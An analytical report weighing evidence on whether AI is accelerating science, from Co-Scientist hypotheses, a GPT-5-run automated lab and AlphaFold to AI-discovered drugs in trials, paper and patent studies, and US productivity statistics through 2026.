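Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it in 2024. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, and had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was the team's own, that some of these bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

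The two days replace only the part of the decade that the team spent looking for the idea. Co-Scientist did no experiments, so the team would still have had to confirm the idea in the lab. Google DeepMind says the early hint would have saved years. If it had saved five of the ten years, the project would have gone twice as fast. Penadés had also studied the problem for years before he described it to Co-Scientist, and a newcomer might not have known what to ask.

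In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He chose two based on the literature and his own experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

This looks like a gain in quality of thought, but five drugs is a small sample. If two of the five work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time. Also, many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

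Laboratories may not be able to test an AI system's idea the way the system proposes. Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had suggested testing the treatment on one kind of eye cell, but the laboratory used another because it was quicker and easier to obtain. The same reader noted that as ideas multiply, laboratories will test a smaller share of them, so the AI's ranking will matter more. Testing a few low-ranked ideas alongside the top-ranked ones would show whether the ranking is any good.

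### GPT-5 and the automated laboratory

If scientists have more ideas than they can test, robots could run more experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this by connecting the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the results.

The task was to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. Researchers mix the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and chemicals, and the mixture produces the protein that the DNA encodes. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, or about 200 a day.

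The best recipe made the test protein, which glows green, for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method. Lower cost and higher yield contributed about equally to the saving, as a litre of the new mixture cost 23% less and produced 27% more protein.

People still did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and fixed chemicals that were clogging the process. They also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Performance improved most in the round when GPT-5 first used these improved materials, but in that round the researchers also gave it internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The experiment had no comparison group in which people or a simpler search program used the same robots, so it cannot show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning.

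The recipe also works better for some proteins than for others. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Each mixture usually needed 20 hours to react, so more than 200 rounds could have run back to back in six months. The project ran only six rounds, each with thousands of recipes. Reaction time was therefore not yet the main limit on the number of rounds, and better organisation could have allowed more. Slower experiments would leave much less room for extra rounds. If each round needed three months of work with animals, only two would fit in six months.

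### What automated laboratories can do in 2026

Other companies run far more experiments than Ginkgo did for this project. Dubach reports in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that Recursion Pharmaceuticals runs millions a week, photographing cells to see how they respond to different treatments. This is far beyond the capacity of an ordinary laboratory, but it has not guaranteed drugs that work. In 2024 Recursion reported that its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels had proved safe in a mid-stage trial but had shown little evidence of a benefit.

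Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI design for a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the system's six parts uses AI to design drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. These measures removed the waiting between steps, which a faster AI could not have done.

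Google DeepMind considers automated laboratories promising but expensive, at an early stage and suitable only for some fields. Robots are good at handling small amounts of liquid in standard plates, but The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* predicts that experiments on animal behaviour will need human hands for many years. According to Smith and colleagues, ingredients and disposable supplies make up most of the cost of running an automated laboratory, so replacing the remaining staff would not make experiments much cheaper.

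### What AlphaFold has done for drug discovery

People worked out roughly 170,000 protein structures in 60 years, and AlphaFold then predicted 200 million within two years, according to The Business Times' *AI for life science*. The yearly rate rose about 35,000-fold, although predictions are less reliable than measurements.

There has been no similar change in the number of new drugs. A protein's structure helps chemists find a ligand, a molecule that binds to the protein. But a drug must also reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough, avoid harming the patient and act on a protein that matters to the disease. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in a leading journal, lists what the searches for a ligand and for a drug must take into account, and the ligand search involves only part of the list. In an article for the Timmerman Report,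 the review's writers add that protein structures were unusually well suited to AI because the available data were so informative. The data on what happens in a patient are much poorer.

Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, made a similar point at a conference in Shanghai. He said that scientists have good models of atoms and proteins but not of people, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

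It is also too early to judge AlphaFold by drug approvals. A ten-year drug programme that began in 2022, when most of the structures became available, would end in 2032. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of the AlphaFold work, is the company best placed to benefit, but Dubach finds that it trails its competitors in clinical trials.

AlphaFold may have broadened research more than it has sped up drug development. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by Programmable Mutter cites a study, partly funded by the company, which found that AlphaFold had made it easier for researchers to work out the structures of little-studied proteins. Some of those proteins could become drug targets, but any resulting drugs would still have to go through the same trials as others.

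### AI-designed drugs in trials

About 175 drugs that AI helped discover have entered human trials, according to The Business Times. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) found that none had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

In phase 1, 80% to 90% of these drugs succeed, compared with about 52% of conventional ones. In phase 2, about 40% succeed, compared with estimates of 29% to 40% for conventional drugs. At these rates, 32 to 36 of every 100 AI candidates would reach phase 3, roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times the 15 to 21 of every 100 conventional ones. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a somewhat higher phase 2 rate for AI drugs, 45% against 29% for the industry, also from limited data.

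Most of the apparent advantage comes from phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) warns that the advantage may not last into later trials, and mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS, identified with AI by Verge Genomics, that failed in an early trial. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher overall success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the journal review calls AI's effect on patients so far "disappointingly limited".

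The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, Takeda (2026) found that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 31% on an older pill and 12% on a placebo. In a separate trial against a newer competitor, Sotyktu, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

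However, zasocitinib is weak evidence about AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both physics-based simulations and machine learning. The drug also acts on a protein that researchers already knew to be a good target. Nimbus's head of research does not call it the first AI drug. The company identified the compound in 2020, so an approval in early 2027 would come six to seven years later. That is a little faster than the median of seven to eight years that Wong and colleagues found for trials and review alone.

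Rentosertib is a better test because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug slows the disease over years.

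A phase 3 trial of rentosertib began treating patients in September 2026, and its main results should arrive around October 2029. Each of the 320 participants, all in China, will receive the drug or a placebo for only 12 of those 37 months. Finding and enrolling patients at 47 hospitals will take most of the remaining time. Enrollment is also slow for an asthma drug that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI. The company treated its first phase 3 patient in January 2026 and does not expect to finish enrolling the 1,572 people it needs until the first half of 2028.

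Faster recruitment could therefore shorten these trials by more than a year, without any change to the drugs or the patients' biology. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help with statistics and FDA paperwork, but doubts it will help much with negotiating contracts and enrolling patients at hundreds of hospitals around the world.

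## Statistics on science and the economy as a whole

Faster work on proofs, software or drug candidates might not speed up science and the economy as a whole. Databases of papers and patents cover nearly every field of research, and national statistics measure how much an economy produces per hour of work. A speed-up that reached many fields should eventually show up in both.

### Scientists who use AI

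*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and early 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI as a research tool, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications largely agreed with those of human experts.

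Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

These gaps do not measure how much AI speeds up scientists' work. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, so it is less likely that AI simply attracted the most able scientists. But Hao and colleagues identified AI users by their papers, so scientists who published more had more chances to be counted as users. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have about a 20% chance of being counted as a user, and one with three papers would have about a 2% chance. Users would then have more papers on average even if AI saved no time.

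AI papers are also too few to have changed the totals much. Even if none of them would have existed without AI, they added less than 1% to the number of papers published since 1980, although their share has risen steeply.

The researchers compared the range of topics by using another model to place papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together. They measured the range of a batch of papers as the distance from its centre to the furthest paper. The typical range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists towards popular problems with plenty of data, where they work in parallel without building on each other's results.

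A narrower range of topics among AI papers does not prove that science as a whole has narrowed. That happens only if scientists give up other topics to write these papers. AI can also supply data where none existed. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no sign yet that early drug development was targeting these proteins.

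Little of the *Nature* study applies directly to the models of 2026. Its data end before AI agents could do long research tasks, and most of the methods it covers find patterns in large datasets. It also misses scientists who use a chatbot to write code or draft text without mentioning it in the abstract. Hao and colleagues saw similar patterns in the first years of generative AI but call that analysis preliminary. They also acknowledge they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The study leaves out mathematics and computer science, where AI has since achieved the most.

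### Why more papers need not mean more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s about as important as those from the 1910s. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries honoured with a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. All such measures are imperfect. For example, AlphaFold does not count as disruptive under the disruption score used in some of this research.

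Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a shortage of easy problems fully explains the slowdown, because new fields keep supplying more of them. They suspect that the large number of papers is partly to blame, and they compare speeding up the writing of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. If each scientist reads 200 papers a year and the field produces two per scientist, the average paper gets 100 readers. If AI triples the number of papers and people read no faster, it gets about 33. Readers then rely more on work that is already famous, unusual ideas are more likely to go unnoticed, and ambitious scientists have more reason to choose safe topics.

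Mistakes could also spread faster. Kapoor and Narayanan have already found that misuse of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Peer reviewers rarely look at the code behind a paper.

AI has made papers far cheaper to write than to review. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) describes a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that produces a machine learning paper for as little as $15. If three experts each spent four hours reviewing it, at the $119 an hour that the TasteVal study paid, the review would cost $1,428, or about 95 times as much. Sakana submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at a leading conference, which also received 40 papers by people. Reviewers accepted one of the three AI-written papers and about 70% of all submissions, though the workshop's standards were much lower than those of the main conference. *AI in scientific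 publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, warns that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is already creating bottlenecks that make publishing slower and more expensive.

One reply is that AI can read, review and replicate papers too. Sakana's system includes its own reviewer, and computers can already check mathematical proofs that no human fully understands. Kapoor and Narayanan mention projects that use AI to find errors in published research. Their essay is about AI as of mid-2025, and the argument weakens as AI gets better at judging work.

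In other fields, checking is harder to automate. An AI system can rerun an analysis in minutes, but only if it has the data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data. The study found that 93% did not, so an AI system could have checked only about 126 papers. AI also cannot confirm a result about mice without experiments on new mice.

More copies of one model as reviewers would not help much, because the copies tend to miss the same errors. Sachs quotes a related worry from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett, who expect a "monoculture of science" in which researchers favour questions that suit AI.

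### Whether ideas or markets hold back growth

Research effort has risen much faster than productivity, and economists usually infer from this that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential census records on US companies from 1977 to 2021 to measure separately how many patents companies get from their research and how much companies grow when they get more patents.

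Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. They fell among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses a 2025 version of the study, companies also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

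Companies also seem to get more from additional research than they used to. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its R&D spending typically got about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 39% more. Even at the 2010s rate, a hundredfold rise in spending would bring only about nine times as many patents. The data include no rise that large, however, and Fort and colleagues do not claim that the relationship is causal.

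Their result is easier to reconcile with the older view than the title suggests. Suppose 100 researchers add 20 patents a year to a stock of 1,000, so the stock grows by 2% a year. When the stock reaches 2,000, the same 20 patents increase it by only 1%. Each researcher finds as many ideas as before, but 2% growth now takes twice as many researchers. Patents also leave out ideas that companies keep secret or cannot patent.

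The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken over the period either. But the growth common to all companies, regardless of their own patents, declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from each other's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets in which less productive companies have gained ground on more productive ones. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds an ageing population and regulation as possible causes, and warns that millions of AI geniuses might not bring a boom.

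Another census study, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that innovations also became obsolete faster. A company can then profit greatly from a new design that mostly replaces a rival's, while the economy gains less.

How much these obstacles would limit an AI boom depends on how they work. Say new ideas alone would raise productivity by 3% a year, but the obstacles reduce that to 2%. If they subtract a fixed percentage point, ideas arriving ten times as fast would raise growth to 29%. If they instead keep a third of ideas from spreading beyond the company that had them, growth would reach 20%. But if companies are already adopting new methods as fast as they can, growth would stay at 2% until they learned to adopt them faster. We cannot tell these cases apart from past data, because research has never sped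 up that much. An ageing population is closer to a fixed subtraction, while slow adoption could cap growth.

### What productivity statistics show in 2026

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

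AI probably explains little of that improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds that the improvement began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

The clearest hint of an effect from AI is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010. In the whole economy, output per worker grew by 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%.

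The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Its additional 6 points of growth would add about 0.4 points to the national figure, nearly half of the rise above the long-run average. These figures don't show that AI caused the rise or that research sped up, because output per worker also rises when companies buy more machines, and data centres have been buying chips at an extraordinary rate.

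Small effects are hard to separate from errors in the statistics. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. And no line in the US national accounts measures AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* points out.

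### How long a speed-up would take to appear

A discovery can raise productivity only after it has become a product and companies have adopted it. In Fort and colleagues' data, a patent takes an average of 2.6 years from application to grant, and new drugs take about ten years to develop. Adoption also takes time. The economist Joël Blit, in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*, says companies first use a new technology to do the same work in the same way, which helps only slightly. He says the large gains come when they reorganise, as Amazon did with bookselling, which requires retraining and further investment. Branstetter, in *The Impact of AI Invention*, notes that earlier technological revolutions took decades to have their full effect on productivity.

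After that, statisticians need enough data to tell a real change from chance. The table uses a baseline of 1.25% a year for ordinary technological growth and assumes that yearly productivity growth normally varies around its average by about one percentage point. A change counts as detectable once it is twice as large as the uncertainty in the new average.

| Speed-up | Fields affected | Rise in yearly growth | Years of data needed |
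|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1.25 points | 3 |
| 10 | All | 11 points | Less than 1 |
| 2 | Those behind 5% of the economy | 0.06 points | About 1,000 |
| 10 | Those behind 5% of the economy | 0.6 points | 13 |

If research in every field became twice as fast in 2026, and the results took five years to develop and adopt, growth would start to rise in 2031 and the increase would become clear in about 2034. If research sped up that much in only a few fields, the effect might never be visible in national statistics, however much it mattered to those fields.
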